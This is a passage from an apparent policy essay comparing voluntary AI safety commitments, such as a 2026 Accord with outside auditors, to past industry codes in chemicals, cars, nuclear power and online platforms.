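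AI has the same problem of definition. The United States has no federal law on frontier models, but California's law took effect two and a half years after the first White House commitments. If state law counts, the largest developers are already subject to binding rules.

These four cases aren't a random sample either. They are well known because they lasted long enough to be studied or ended in a famous law, and codes that quietly fell apart after a year left few records. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observed that such codes appear in industries the public already regards as unsafe or untrustworthy. Those industries probably face more pressure for a law than most.

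Law replaced the two European regimes, and the two American ones survived. This might be because of how the regimes were designed, or because the European Commission can propose a law and steer it through, while a bill in Congress can fail at many stages. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and AI developers are subject to both systems.

### Where AI fits

The 2026 Accord most resembles Responsible Care after 2005, because in both, outsiders check controls that companies choose for themselves. The chemical industry's experience suggests that such checks may change little unless the auditor can question the target as well as the controls. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. There is no such public record of AI models' dangerous behaviour, so an equally ineffective AI programme could go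 unnoticed for much longer.

The carmakers' promise is a poor model for most of what AI developers do, because AI safety has no equivalent of grams per kilometre. Its intermediate target is still a useful warning, because the carmakers met that easy target in 2003 and then missed the one that mattered. Hiring an auditor by 31 December 2026 is also easy, and if all six signatories do it, that will be little evidence of whether they fix what the auditor finds.

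Nuclear power is the example that AI companies would most like to follow, and it is the hardest to copy. As in nuclear power, one company's accident could hurt all of the handful of developers, and METR's staff inside Anthropic see much of what an INPO inspector would. But electric utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by showing their faults to one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. INPO also depended on a regulator that could act on its findings, and a standards body for AI would need that link more than it would need better inspectors. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could force a model off the market, but it has no settled procedure for doing so when an evaluator reports a problem.

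In Europe, AI has already moved from purely voluntary rules to law, as online platforms did, but faster. The EU's disinformation code came almost five years before the law behind it began to apply, while its AI code was written to implement an existing law. Meta's refusal to sign the AI code therefore resembles Twitter's exit from the disinformation code, since both companies still had to obey the law.

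Federal AI policy in the United States is closer to the history of chemicals, in that a voluntary programme could easily last for decades while governments add binding rules. Many of the binding rules for chemicals were federal, though, whereas those for AI have come from the states, and Congress could still override them.
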